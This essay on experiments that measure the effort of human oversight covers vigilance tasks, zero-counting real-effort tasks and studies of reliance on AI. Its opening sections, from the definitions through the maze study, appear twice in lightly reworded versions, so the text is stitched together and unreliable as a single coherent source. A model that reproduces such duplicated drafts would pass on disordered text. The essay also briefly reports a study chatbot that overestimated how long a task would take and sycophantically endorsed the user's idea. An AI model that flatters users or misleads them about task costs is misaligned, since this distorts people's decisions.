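# Measuring the cognitive cost of vigilance and monitoring in human oversight experiments

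## Effort, cost, fatigue and vigilance told apart

Human oversight experiments are studies in which people supervise an automated system while researchers record which of its mistakes they notice and how hard they work to find them. The system may be a radar set, a baggage scanner or an AI model that extracts figures from company reports. Most of its output is correct, so the supervisor spends long stretches finding nothing wrong. This takes mental work, and many people would pay to avoid it. Researchers measure this by giving participants tedious tasks with a countable output, such as counting the zeros in a grid of digits or watching a dial for a rare jump. They record how much participants do, how well they do it, and how much money they turn down to do something easier.

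Research on watching began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force recruited the British psychologist Norman Mackworth to study its radar operators, who tended to miss rare, irregular signals towards the end of a watch. Mackworth simulated the task in the laboratory with a blank clock face whose hand occasionally made a larger jump than usual, and published his findings in 1948. Over a two-hour session, detections fell by 10 to 15 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly for the remaining ninety minutes. Afterwards, operators' duty shifts became shorter. Economists turned to tedious tasks to learn how pay and competition change the amount of work people do. They needed work that participants could do in a laboratory and experimenters could count. In these "real-effort tasks", participants do work with a measurable output instead of choosing a number that stands for effort.

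### An automated counter

Suppose a program counts the zeros in a grid of 15 by 10 cells, each holding a zero or a one. A supervisor sees the grid on a screen with the program's reported total beneath it, say 73 zeros. The supervisor can accept the report with one click, or recount the 150 cells and type in a different total. The program's error rate, the share of its reports that are wrong, is 10 percent. Checking means making an effort to find out whether a given report is right instead of accepting it. For this program, checking means recounting.

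Three terms describe the supervisor's performance. A hit is a wrong report that the supervisor rejects. A miss is a wrong report that the supervisor accepts. A false alarm is a correct report that the supervisor rejects, perhaps after miscounting. The terms come from signal detection, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, traces their use for human monitors back at least to work by Sorkin and Woods in 1985. None of them covers the most common outcome of a careful recount, which is confirming that the program was right. If the program is wrong 10 percent of the time, a supervisor who recounts every grid without a mistake will confirm its total nine times in ten. These confirmations take work but don't change the final answers, and they are the part of the job that supervisors are most tempted to skip.

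### Why the cost needs a number

Suppose a correct final total earns the supervisor 10 cents and a wrong one costs 10 cents. The program is right on 90 percent of grids, and the supervisor's own recounts are right on 95 percent. Accepting every report earns 8 cents per grid on average, and recounting every grid earns 9. The extra accuracy is worth one cent per grid, so anyone who would pay more than that to avoid counting 150 digits does better by accepting the report, even though their own count is more reliable.

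Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the general rule. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β),

where P_AI is the probability that the AI is right, P_H the probability that the person is right when working alone, γ the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of the effort. Higher stakes shrink the last term, but it vanishes only when λ is zero.

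An experiment in which checking has no cost sets λ to zero. If a button revealed the true total at once and at no charge, every participant with any interest in the money would press it every time, and we would learn nothing about a supervisor who has to recount. A cost that is present but unmeasured is only a little better. If participants recount a third of the grids, they may find counting unpleasant, believe that the program almost never errs, or think the money is too small to bother about. *Counting the Bandages* raises a version of this problem, in which workers may check little because they over-trust a model or because they know the true error rate and have little at stake. Varying the stakes or telling participants the error rate helps to separate those two explanations, but the size of λ remains unknown.

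That size matters for remedies too. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who work out the answer themselves and get it right. In their model, the bonus that cancels the pull towards accepting equals λ divided by P_H, so it can't be calculated without a figure for λ. If recounting a grid costs our supervisor the equivalent of 2 cents, the bonus should be about 2.1 cents. In their own experiment, participants classified 30 distorted images under a five-minute limit meant to simulate the cost of effort. The limit makes effort scarce, but it does not by itself measure what that effort is worth to participants.

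### Demand, effort, cost, fatigue, vigilance

Everyday talk of "hard work" runs several things together, and an experimenter who does the same will misread the data.

Task demand is what a task requires of anyone who does it properly. The experimenter sets it, and can double it by doubling the grid. Cognitive effort is the mental work a particular person puts in, which may be far less than the task requires. A supervisor who glances at a grid of 600 cells and clicks accept has faced a hard task with almost no effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, raised demand in this way. Their participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, and the mazes grew from 10 × 10 cells to 25 × 25 and 50 × 50. When participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted wrong suggestions more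 often in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. The researchers explain this by arguing that engaging with the maze took more effort as it grew, while going along with the AI did not. I think that is probably right, but acceptance alone cannot establish it, because someone who traces a long path, gets lost and falls back on the suggestion leaves the same record as someone who never tried.

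## Effort, cost, fatigue and vigilance told apart

In human oversight experiments, people supervise an automated system while researchers record which of its mistakes they notice and how hard they work to find them. The system may be a radar set, a baggage scanner or an AI model that reads figures out of company reports. Most of its output is right, so the supervisor, who watches or checks that output, spends long stretches finding nothing wrong. This takes mental work, and many people would pay to avoid it. To measure this, researchers give participants tedious tasks with a countable output, such as counting the zeros in a grid of digits or watching a dial for a rare jump. They record how much participants do, how well they do it, and how much money they turn down to do something easier.

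Research on vigilance began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force recruited the British psychologist Norman Mackworth to study its radar operators, who tended to miss rare, irregular signals towards the end of a watch. Mackworth simulated the task with a blank clock face whose hand occasionally made a larger jump than usual, and published his findings in 1948. Detections fell by 10 to 15 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour session and continued to fall more slowly after that. Operators then worked shorter shifts. Economists used tedious tasks for a different purpose, to study in the laboratory how pay and competition change the amount of work people do. In what they call a real-effort task, participants do actual work with a measurable output instead of choosing a number that stands for effort.

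### An automated counter

As an example, a supervisor sees a grid of 15 by 10 cells, each holding a zero or a one, and a program reports the number of zeros, say 73. The supervisor can accept the report with one click, or recount the 150 cells and type in a different total. The program's error rate, the share of its reports that are wrong, is 10 percent. Checking means spending effort to find out whether a report is right, which here means recounting.

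A hit is a wrong report that the supervisor rejects, and a miss is a wrong report that the supervisor accepts. A false alarm is a correct report that the supervisor rejects, perhaps after miscounting. These terms come from the study of signal detection, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, traces the practice of treating human monitors as signal detectors back at least to work by Sorkin and Woods in 1985. The most common outcome of a careful recount is a correct report that the supervisor accepts, which none of these three terms covers. If the program has an error rate of 10 percent, a supervisor who recounts every grid correctly will confirm its total about nine times in ten. Those recounts don't change the final answers, so it is understandable that a supervisor would want to skip them.

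### Why the cost needs a number

Suppose that a correct final total earns the supervisor 10 cents and a wrong one costs 10 cents. The program is right on 90 percent of grids, and the supervisor's own recounts are right on 95 percent. Accepting every report earns an average of 8 cents per grid and recounting every grid earns 9, so the extra accuracy is worth one cent per grid. A supervisor who would pay more than a cent to avoid counting 150 digits does better by accepting the report, even though their own count is more reliable.

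Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the general rule. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β),

where P_AI is the probability that the AI is right, P_H the probability that the person is right when working alone, γ the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of the effort. Higher stakes shrink the last term, but it vanishes only when λ is zero.

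An experiment with free checking sets λ to zero. If a button revealed the true total instantly and for free, every participant with any interest in the money would press it every time, and we would learn nothing about a supervisor who has to recount. An experiment in which checking has a cost that isn't measured is only a little better. Suppose participants recount a third of the grids. They may find counting unpleasant, believe that the program almost never errs, or think the money is too little to bother about. *Counting the Bandages* contains a version of this problem, since a worker may check little either because they over-trust the model or because they know the true error rate and have little at stake. Varying the stakes or telling participants the error rate helps separate those two explanations, but the size of λ remains unknown.

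That size also matters for remedies. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who work out the answer themselves and get it right. In their model, the bonus that exactly cancels the pull towards accepting is λ divided by P_H, so calculating it requires a figure for λ. If the effort of recounting a grid is equivalent to 2 cents for the supervisor, the bonus should be about 2.1 cents. In their own experiment, where participants classified 30 distorted images, they imposed a five-minute limit to simulate the cost of effort. The limit makes effort scarce, but does not by itself show how much that effort is worth to anyone.

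### Demand, effort, cost, fatigue, vigilance

Everyday talk of "hard work" runs several things together, and an experimenter who does the same will misread the data.

Task demand is what a task requires of anyone who does it properly. The experimenter sets it, and can raise it by enlarging the grid. Cognitive effort is the mental work a particular person puts in, which may be far less. A supervisor who glances at a grid of 600 cells, decides that the total looks about right and clicks accept has made almost no effort on a demanding task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, raised demand by enlarging mazes. Their participants looked for the exit with help from a simulated AI, in mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 cells. When participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted wrong suggestions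 more often in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. The researchers argue that the larger maze took more effort to solve, while accepting the AI's suggestion took no more effort than before. That is probably right, but acceptance alone cannot establish it, because someone who traces a long path, gets lost and falls back on the suggestion is recorded the same way as someone who never tried.

Cognitive cost is how much a person dislikes the effort of a task, measured by what they give up to avoid it. A participant may count zeros perfectly and still dislike it enough to accept half the pay for a different task, while a keen chess player spends an evening on much harder thinking for no pay. Psychologists disagree about why thinking has a cognitive cost. Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, review proposals that the cost is lost leisure,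 the other things one could be doing, or a fuel that runs down. They suggest that the brain rations its energy, so what looks like dislike of effort may be a way of saving energy for later. Defining cognitive cost by what people give up works under any of these theories. If Christie and Schrater are right, though, what a supervisor would give up to avoid recounting one grid should depend on how many more they expect to face, and a measurement from a ten-minute session might not hold for a full shift.

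Fatigue is a state brought on by sustained work, in which further effort feels harder or performance suffers, and which rest relieves. A task can have a cost from the start, so a participant can loathe the first grid while still fresh, whereas fatigue builds with time on task, meaning how long a person has worked without a break. Christie and Schrater built their model for spans of roughly 20 minutes to several hours because, in their account, subjective mental fatigue develops over that time. A three-minute experiment can therefore measure the cost of effort but is unlikely to produce fatigue. A steady score doesn't rule out fatigue, because an exhausted supervisor offered triple pay for the last twenty grids may still get every recount right. Christie and Schrater cite experiments in which larger rewards led people to put more effort into certain tasks, and such extra effort can hide fatigue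 from anyone who looks only at results.

Vigilance is keeping attention on a source of information over a long period in order to notice rare events. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, list security staff, drivers, baggage screeners and air traffic controllers among the people whose work depends on it. Vigilance does not depend only on how rested someone is, since a tired guard who expects an inspection may still be vigilant. The vigilance decrement is a measured fall in detections, or slowing of responses, over the course of a watch. Fatigue is only one possible cause, and researchers still disagree about whether the decrement occurs because the watcher has too much to do or too little. Studies have found that people watching for a rare signal show signs of heavy mental work and stress, although psychologists had long regarded the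 task as undemanding.

### Watching and checking

Supervising a machine can mean watching continuously, as Mackworth's operators did, or checking finished outputs one at a time. An operator who looks away when a radar echo appears will miss it, so watching takes effort every minute, even when nothing happens. Finished outputs remain available, so the supervisor of the automated counter can take a break, skip a grid or recount one twice. Checking therefore takes effort item by item, with a new decision each time.

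Experimenters imitate continuous watching with detection tasks, in which participants watch a stream of events and respond to rare targets. They imitate item-by-item checking with small tasks that have a right answer, such as counting zeros. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), for example, 2,784 participants each reviewed ten items, checking carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through than those who only had to flag them. Finding an error and acting on it can therefore carry separate costs. The researchers call a miss "undercorrection" and a false alarm "overcorrection".

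People do not always recognise which job they have. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests, and most first set out to grade every test by hand and compare the marks. This is the most demanding way to check, since it takes as much effort as grading without the AI. Some approaches they felt better about were more selective, such as looking at borderline cases or at tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

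Many real jobs mix watching and checking. A baggage screener judges one bag at a time, but the bags keep coming for hours and almost none contains a weapon. An item-by-item task requires vigilance when errors are rare and the session is long, but many experiments have frequent errors and short sessions. In the easy and medium condition of the maze study, the AI was wrong on six of thirty test mazes, and an error rate of one in five does not represent well a job where errors turn up once a week.

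### Chosen effort and real effort

An experimenter can also run the task without having anyone count grids. In a chosen-effort experiment, the participant chooses how many grids to "recount" from a table that lists a price for each number. Recounting 0 grids might cost nothing, 10 grids 5 cents and 20 grids 15 cents. The computer deducts the price from the participant's earnings and calculates how many errors that much checking would have caught.

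A chosen-effort experiment gives the experimenter control over the cost of effort. The experimenter sets that cost in a table, so it is known exactly and is the same for every participant, and skill plays no part. The design also fits how theorists write about oversight. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker picks a verification effort *s* between 0 and 1, and a function φ(*s*) gives the chance of detecting an AI error. That chance is zero at zero effort and rises with effort, but by less with each added unit. A chosen-effort experiment can reproduce such a function exactly and test whether people choose as the theory predicts.

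With a real-effort task, the experimenter gives up that control and has to infer the cost from behaviour. Participants differ in how fast they count and in how much they mind it, so a low score may reflect slow counting, a strong dislike or a small reward. The advantage is that the boredom and the slips are real. For some questions, the choice between real and chosen effort hardly seems to matter. *Real Effort Versus Chosen Effort in Experiments* (2007), a short comparison in an economics journal, reports results that support treating them as equivalent. In another experiment, on contributions to a common pot, participants made identical decisions whether they faced a stylised choice of effort, a pointless task or a task with a useful product.

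Those findings are reassuring for economists who study contributions or wages, but they apply less well to oversight. When participants choose effort from a table of prices, the experimenter sets the cost of the fortieth recount, and participants only tick a box, which doesn't tire them. Experiments with chosen effort can therefore test how supervisors respond to a known cost, but not measure what the cost is or how it changes over an afternoon. To study fatigue and vigilance, experimenters need participants to do the work.

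### What a score stands for

Researchers cannot observe effort directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable task or score that stands in for it. A proxy's usefulness depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it captures what researchers say it captures. With the automated counter, a supervisor who never recounts and one who recounts every grid badly can both miss many wrong reports, so the obvious proxy for effort, the share of wrong reports caught, may not distinguish them. The time spent on each grid helps to tell them apart, unless the supervisor was not paying attention to the grid during that time.

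Studies of people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) show how much such proxies can diverge. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change, so measuring speed alone would have made the interface look like a success. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed level across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied considerably.

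Another, more recent weakness of real-effort scores is that a language model may have done the work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 8 standard real-effort tasks to 23 language models and found that the models could solve most of them accurately at negligible cost. A participant working unsupervised at home can give a zero-counting grid to a chatbot, and the experimenter will then record the chatbot's score as the participant's effort.

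## Counting tasks and how shortcuts are kept out

The grid in the automated counter example comes from a real experiment. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011) tested whether people work longer when they expect to earn more. They needed a task that participants would rather not do, so they had students at the University of Bonn count the zeros in tables of 150 randomly ordered zeros and ones. Other economists have since used the task or built variants of it.

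### The original task

Each student worked alone in a room with the door closed. The screen showed a table and a box for the answer. A new table appeared after each correct answer. After a wrong answer, the student had two more tries at the same table, and a third mistake cost them the pay for one table. The first stage lasted four minutes and paid 10 cents per correct table. Students learned from it how hard the work was, and the researchers used it to measure each student's speed.

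In the main stage, students could count for up to an hour and stop at any time by clicking a button. Each correct table now added 20 cents to their earnings, but they had only a 50% chance of receiving those earnings. Before starting, each student chose one of two closed envelopes. One contained a card for their earnings and the other a card for a fixed payment, which was 3 euros for half the students and 7 euros for the rest. They opened the envelope only after they had stopped counting.

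Students with the 3-euro card stopped after earning 7.37 euros on average, which took about 32 minutes, or roughly 37 tables at 50 seconds each. Students with the 7-euro card worked about six minutes longer, which the researchers took as evidence that expectations affect effort. Later experiments of this type have not clearly supported that conclusion, but the dispute is about expectations and is not evidence against the task.

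The deduction after three mistakes discourages guessing. If each of the 150 cells is equally likely to hold a zero or a one, the most likely total is 75, and someone who types 75 without looking will be right about 6.5 percent of the time. Typing 74, 75 and 76 in turn succeeds about 19 percent of the time. At 10 cents per table with no deduction, those three guesses would earn 1.9 cents on average for a few seconds of typing, a better rate than counting. With the deduction, they lose about 6 cents on average. Students made three mistakes on a table only 59 times, against almost 12,000 correct counts.

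Experimenters can also penalize mistakes with lost time instead of lost money. In *Temptation* (2024), online workers who chose how to split their work between days counted the zeros in rows of 16 digits. The program marked each row right or wrong, and workers had to correct their mistakes before submitting, so every submitted row was correct and output was easy to compare. However, workers could try one number after another. For a random row, a guess of eight would be right about one time in five, although guessing saves little time when counting takes only a few seconds.

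Abeler and colleagues chose the task partly because it requires no prior knowledge, so students of any subject can do it straight away. There is little to learn, so the fortieth table should be about as hard as the first for someone who isn't tired. The researchers describe the task as "boring and pointless", and were therefore confident that students found the effort unpleasant. They also had no use for the totals. Otherwise, some students might have worked longer to return a favour, and their output would have reflected gratitude as well as willingness to work. Students started at least 20 minutes apart so that nobody would stop because a neighbour had.

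### What a good task requires

These reasons suggest conditions for any real-effort task. The experimenter must be able to measure output. Skill should matter little, and participants should improve little with practice and have no interest in the work for its own sake. Output should also rise with effort, or a participant who tries hard will get the same score as one who doesn't. Zero counting does not meet all these conditions perfectly. Students who counted faster in the first stage completed more tables in the main stage, so Abeler and colleagues controlled for first-stage speed.

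In letter decoding, participants look up letters in a key and type the matching digits. If the key never changes, they soon memorize parts of it. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, therefore generated a new key after every attempt at a 12-letter sequence. Benndorf, Rau and Sölch (2019), in *Minimizing learning in repeated real-effort tasks*, also shuffled the positions of the letters in the key so that participants couldn't remember where to look. They report that performance rises by 15 to 30 percent during other experiments with repeated real-effort tasks. In their own experiment, it rose by 8 percent from the first of ten periods to the last, and by only 2 or 3 percent from the first half to the second. Decoding with a changing key is therefore a good choice when learning is the main worry. Output can also be counted exactly, and it rises with the number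 of letters a participant looks up. Researchers can easily check interest by asking participants, as Fallucchi and Kaufmann did when they had them rate the task's tediousness from 1 to 10 before offering them more of it.

Gill and Prowse (2013), in *A Novel Computerized Real Effort Task Based on Sliders*, put 48 sliders on a screen, each running from 0 to 100, and gave participants two minutes to move as many as they could to exactly 50. They argue that this has advantages over counting, since every repetition is identical and nobody can score by guessing. It also produces a fine-grained score quickly. Participants positioned more than 20 sliders in two minutes, while a typical student in the Bonn experiment would have finished two or three tables in that time. But participants kept improving even after two practice rounds, and the average score rose about 19 percent, from 22.2 sliders in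 the first paid round to 26.3 in the tenth. Stable differences between people accounted for most of the variation that the prize and the round number left unexplained, and some of that is presumably skill with a mouse.

In string entry, participants copy a short string of slashes, brackets, underscores and spaces from an image. The score is exact, more typing produces more strings, and participants are unlikely to enjoy it. However, a participant who has to hunt for the backslash will be slow at first and faster after a few strings, so skill and learning probably matter more than in counting. Scoring can also be harsh. In the version Belotti and colleagues used, a string with a single missing space is marked wrong and counts the same as no attempt.

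Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, turned zero counting into a clicking task, which 1,561 online workers completed. The workers had to click every copy of a given emoji in a grid that started at 3 × 3 and gained a row or a column each time, while the pay per grid stayed the same. They had one second per emoji plus six seconds and could not submit early, so the first grid took 15 seconds and the ninth, with 49 emojis, took 55. Pay per minute fell with each grid, and the researchers used the point at which a worker quit to measure how much work people would supply at a given rate.

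Because the time is fixed, practice cannot make anyone finish sooner, although it can make the work easier. The researchers also recorded how long the pointer stayed still, so they could subtract idle time from time worked. The condition that nobody should enjoy the task failed for at least one worker, who never quit and spent about 7 hours and 40 minutes on the study. When the researchers asked why, the worker replied, "I completed all 3 sections because I enjoyed it." One person hardly changes an average over 1,561 people, but for that person the number of grids doesn't measure tolerance of unpleasant work.

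### Shortcuts and remedies

A participant who finds a shortcut produces more output with less effort, so the count no longer measures effort. Some shortcuts come from the way a program generates the grids. If every ten-cell row in a 15-row grid contains exactly five zeros, a participant who notices can count one row and multiply by 15. Drawing every cell at random and making a new grid each time removes the pattern.

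Participants can also save work by counting the rarer symbol and subtracting from the total. A grid with 120 zeros and 30 ones then takes about as much work as one with 30 zeros, but an experimenter who judges difficulty by the number of zeros would think it four times as hard. Keeping the two symbols close to equal in number removes most of the advantage, but if they were always exactly equal, participants could answer 75 without counting. A reasonable compromise is to make each cell equally likely to be a zero or a one, which puts about 96 percent of totals between 63 and 87. Grids with many different emojis avoid the problem, because participants would have to count all the other emojis before subtracting.

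If the grid is ordinary text on a web page, a participant can paste it into a word processor, search for "0" and read off the number of matches. Showing the grid as an image prevents this, but a participant could still give the image to an AI model.

To prevent shortcuts in the slider task, Gill and Prowse removed the scroll wheels from the mice and unplugged the keyboards, because a scroll wheel makes a slider much easier to position and the arrow keys can move it without dragging. They also staggered the sliders so that participants couldn't place one by lining it up with the one above. Online experimenters can stagger sliders too, but they can't unplug a participant's keyboard at home. Adamo and Cantarella found a remedy that works online. They revealed their emoji grid row by row, at about one second per emoji, to stop workers from clicking the whole grid as soon as it appeared.

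Sometimes the simplest remedy is to tell everyone the shortcut. Abeler and colleagues advised their students to count zeros in pairs and double the result, and to keep their place with the mouse cursor. Students who would otherwise have discovered this partway through could use it from the first table, which reduces both learning during the task and differences between people.

### Testing for learning

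Experimenters should still check whether participants speed up. A useful measure is time per correct item, which is the total time spent on a block of trials, including the time spent on wrong answers, divided by the number of correct answers. Suppose one participant counts 40 grids, with one try at each:

| Grids | Correct | Total time | Time per correct grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 8 | 480 s | 60 s |
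| 11–20 | 9 | 486 s | 54 s |
| 21–30 | 9 | 468 s | 52 s |
| 31–40 | 9 | 459 s | 51 s |

The time per correct grid falls by 15 percent from the first block to the last. Most of the fall happens early, so if the experimenter treats the first ten grids as practice, a fall of less than 6 percent remains. This participant mainly became more accurate, so the time per attempt, which only falls from 48 seconds to about 46, would have hidden much of the learning.

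Group averages can mislead when people are free to stop. Suppose a fast counter takes 40 seconds per grid, a slow one takes 80, and neither improves. Their average is 60 seconds, but if the slow counter leaves halfway through, it drops to 40, which looks like a lot of learning. Comparing each person with their own earlier performance is therefore better. Gill and Prowse used a regression that gives each participant a separate baseline, and found a gain of 0.43 sliders per round.

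If the time per correct grid stays at 60 seconds throughout, practice and fatigue may be offsetting each other, since practice speeds people up and fatigue slows them down. A fatigue study should therefore let participants do most of their learning before measurement begins. The order of conditions matters too. If everyone counted the first ten grids alone and the next ten with an AI's help, the participant in the table would appear to have gained six seconds per grid from the AI, although the whole gain came from practice. Having half the participants start with the AI removes this bias from the comparison of averages. Any price per grid calculated later will also depend on whether the grids come from the first block or the last.

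### Counting with an AI

Counting suits oversight experiments because the experimenter knows the right answer and can set the AI's error rate. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, registered such an experiment in August 2026. They planned to recruit 400 online participants for three modules of 30 object-counting tasks, similar to the image puzzles that websites use to screen out bots. Half the participants have access to an AI in the first module and half in the second. They can click to reveal its recommended count, and click again to fill it in as their answer. Before the third module, participants state the most they would pay for access to the AI. The computer then draws a price between $0.05 and $1.05, and those who offered at least that much pay the drawn price and get access.

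A correct answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so accepting every recommendation earns an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per task. In the group with the 25-cent penalty, a participant who counts correctly 95 percent of the time earns an average of 22.5 cents per task, about 14 cents more than by accepting. Participants who accept anyway must be short of time, dislike counting a lot, or be wrong about the AI's accuracy or their own. The researchers ask participants to estimate both their own accuracy and the AI's, and reward good estimates of the AI's.

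Recording the two clicks separately usefully distinguishes looking at a recommendation from adopting it, but doesn't show whether the participant checked it. Someone who counts 14 objects, sees that the AI's answer is also 14 and clicks to fill it in makes the same clicks as someone who never counted, although the time taken might distinguish them. As in the maze study, the AI also makes mistakes too often to represent a job where they are rare. The registry entry, last updated on 15 September 2026, lists the study as ongoing, with its last session due on 7 October, and contains no results or public data.

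Other researchers have used counting as the participants' own task or as work that someone else reviews. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot while deciding how many tables of digits to commit to counting. When one participant asked how long the work would take, the chatbot estimated one to two minutes for a table of 64 digits. At the pace of the Bonn students, it would take about 20 seconds. The participant mentioned 20 tables and committed to 10. We can't tell whether the estimate influenced that choice, but the discrepancy is a good reason to let people try a task before they decide how much of it to do. The chatbot also agreed that treating the count as a game could make it more engaging, which is undesirable because the task is supposed to be dull.

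In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), online workers counted emojis in five rounds of increasing difficulty. A second group then looked through those tasks, and the researchers told them they didn't need to count the emojis. Looking through the tasks gave the second group a sense of how hard the work was, but it involved no checking, so it doesn't measure how much effort checking takes.

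A task can also be useful because extra effort hardly helps. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 participants sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each first answer, participants saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85 percent of the time, and they could switch to it if it differed from theirs. Almog told half of them that a researcher would discuss their use of the AI in a short video call afterwards. That half followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half, and their final accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

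Almog wanted to be sure that the prospect of the call hadn't simply made people look harder at the images, so he picked a task with "minimal learning potential and limited returns to additional effort". First answers were about as accurate, and took about as long, in both groups. Across all participants, each extra ten seconds on a first answer was associated with accuracy that was 2.2 points lower. This is probably because people spend more time on images they find confusing, but it does suggest that extra time does little to improve accuracy. The task therefore suits an experimenter who wants to hold effort fixed and study something else, but it can't be used to measure effort. When someone counts a grid a second time, by contrast, they have a good chance of catching a mistake.

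### When a language model does the counting

Online participants can hand some tasks to a chatbot more easily than others. Belotti and colleagues tested 23 language models on eight tasks, including the Bonn counting task, and ran each task 20 times per model using screenshots. On average, the models got 27.2 percent of the counting grids exactly right, compared with 37 percent for string entry and 94.1 percent for letter decoding. So changing the decoding key, which works well against human learning, does almost nothing to stop a language model.

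Counting tasks are less safe than the average accuracy suggests, because a participant who wants to cheat can choose the best model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best one tested, got 85 percent of the grids and 75 percent of the strings right. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if the model took more than two minutes or exceeded a fairly tight limit on output length, including reasoning. Someone cheating at home could allow more time and longer output. The newest models tested date from March 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. No test of those models on the same tasks seems to have appeared by early October, but accuracy across the eight tasks had been rising quickly, by 22 percentage points between two versions of Gemini Pro. Experimenters should assume that a current model can count a grid of zeros unless they have tested it and found that it can't.

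Using a model to cheat also costs little. The researchers assumed pay of 25 cents per correct answer, so 20 grids with 17 correct would pay $4.25. For the two models with the best overall accuracy, 20 runs of a task cost less than 25 cents on average. Cheating with any of the 23 models would have been profitable, with average profits ranging from $2.66 to $3.92 per 20 runs.

A deduction for wrong answers helps against weak models. If a mistake costs as much as a correct answer earns, and each grid allows only one try, a model that is right 27 percent of the time loses about 11 cents per grid, while one that is right 85 percent of the time still makes 17.5 cents.

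Belotti and colleagues recommend tasks that depend on perception, such as counting zeros and string entry, over calculations such as addition, which every model solved every time. This is sensible, but their own results for the best model suggest that perceptual tasks won't protect an experiment for long.

They also suggest giving participants similar tasks with and without pay. The models' average accuracy stayed between 68.1 and 68.6 percent regardless of what they were told about pay or about acting like a human, so a participant whose results don't change with pay might be using a model. But participants choose when to use a model, and someone who counts the paid grids by hand and sends the unpaid ones to a chatbot could show an ordinary response to pay. The test could also wrongly flag an honest participant, who may try equally hard on both.

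They also suggest looking at performance over the session. People usually improve with practice or get worse as they tire, while a model's accuracy has no such trend. This check is more useful in a long session than a short one. It is also hard to reconcile with the effort to find tasks that involve little learning, because a rested person doing such a task well should have steady accuracy too.

Experimenters can make cheating harder by changing the interface. A grid that appears row by row, with a short time limit and a click required on each target, takes more work to outsource than a single picture with a box for the total. Records of clicks and pointer movements may reveal long pauses followed by a sudden correct answer. These measures won't stop everyone, since researchers have already built AI agents that complete online surveys by controlling the mouse and keyboard. Belotti and colleagues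 note, however, that such agents are slower and more expensive.

Hidden help from a chatbot is especially damaging in an oversight experiment. A participant who sends each grid to a second AI may catch most of the first AI's mistakes with almost no effort, and the experimenter would conclude that people find checking easy. The safest setup for measuring the effort of checking is still the one Abeler and colleagues used, with participants in a room at the experimenter's computer, provided that they leave their phones outside.

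## Detection tasks and how they are scored

In a detection task the experimenter sets the pace, whereas people who count zeros work at their own. The experimenter chooses how many events appear per minute (the event rate), what share of them are targets (the target rate) and how long the watch lasts. These choices affect how much performance declines, and the way participants respond limits what the experimenter can learn from the decline.

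### Five common tasks

Experimenters adjust all of these tasks to suit their purposes, but typical settings are as follows:

| Task | Events per minute | Targets | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth clock | 60 | about 1% | up to 2 hours |
| Psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) | about 10 | every event | 10 minutes or less |
| Continuous performance task, gradual version | 75 | 10% | 8 minutes |
| Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) | 52 | 11% | about 4 minutes |
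| Continuous Temporal Expectancy Task (CTET) | 72 | 10% | blocks of several minutes |

The hand of the Mackworth clock moves once a second, and participants watch for larger jumps, which occur 12 times in 20 minutes. The usual score is the share of these jumps that participants report. It leaves out false alarms, so someone who responds to every doubtful movement may look better than someone who responds only when certain. It also doesn't measure attention between the larger jumps, which are 100 seconds apart on average, so a participant could daydream for a minute and still get a perfect score.

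The psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) measures how quickly participants press a key to stop a timer that appears at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. Dinges and Powell developed it in 1985 to study sleep loss, and *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field's first 75 years, reports that even three-minute versions are sensitive to sleep loss. Researchers look at the average reaction time, the slowest tenth of responses and the share of responses that take half a second or more. Practice hardly changes the scores, which is useful in a study of fatigue. But because every event is a target, the PVT can't measure how well participants would judge whether something is wrong, such as a total they have to approve.

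Continuous performance tasks differ in how often participants must respond. In one version, Nuechterlein and colleagues showed participants a stream of blurry digits, with zero as the target. If participants respond only to targets, a missing response may mean that they decided the digit wasn't a zero or that they had stopped looking. In the gradual version, photographs of cities and mountains fade into one another, and participants press a key for every city but not for the rare mountain. These frequent responses let researchers follow attention from moment to moment, but a press on a mountain may be a habit that the participant failed to stop.

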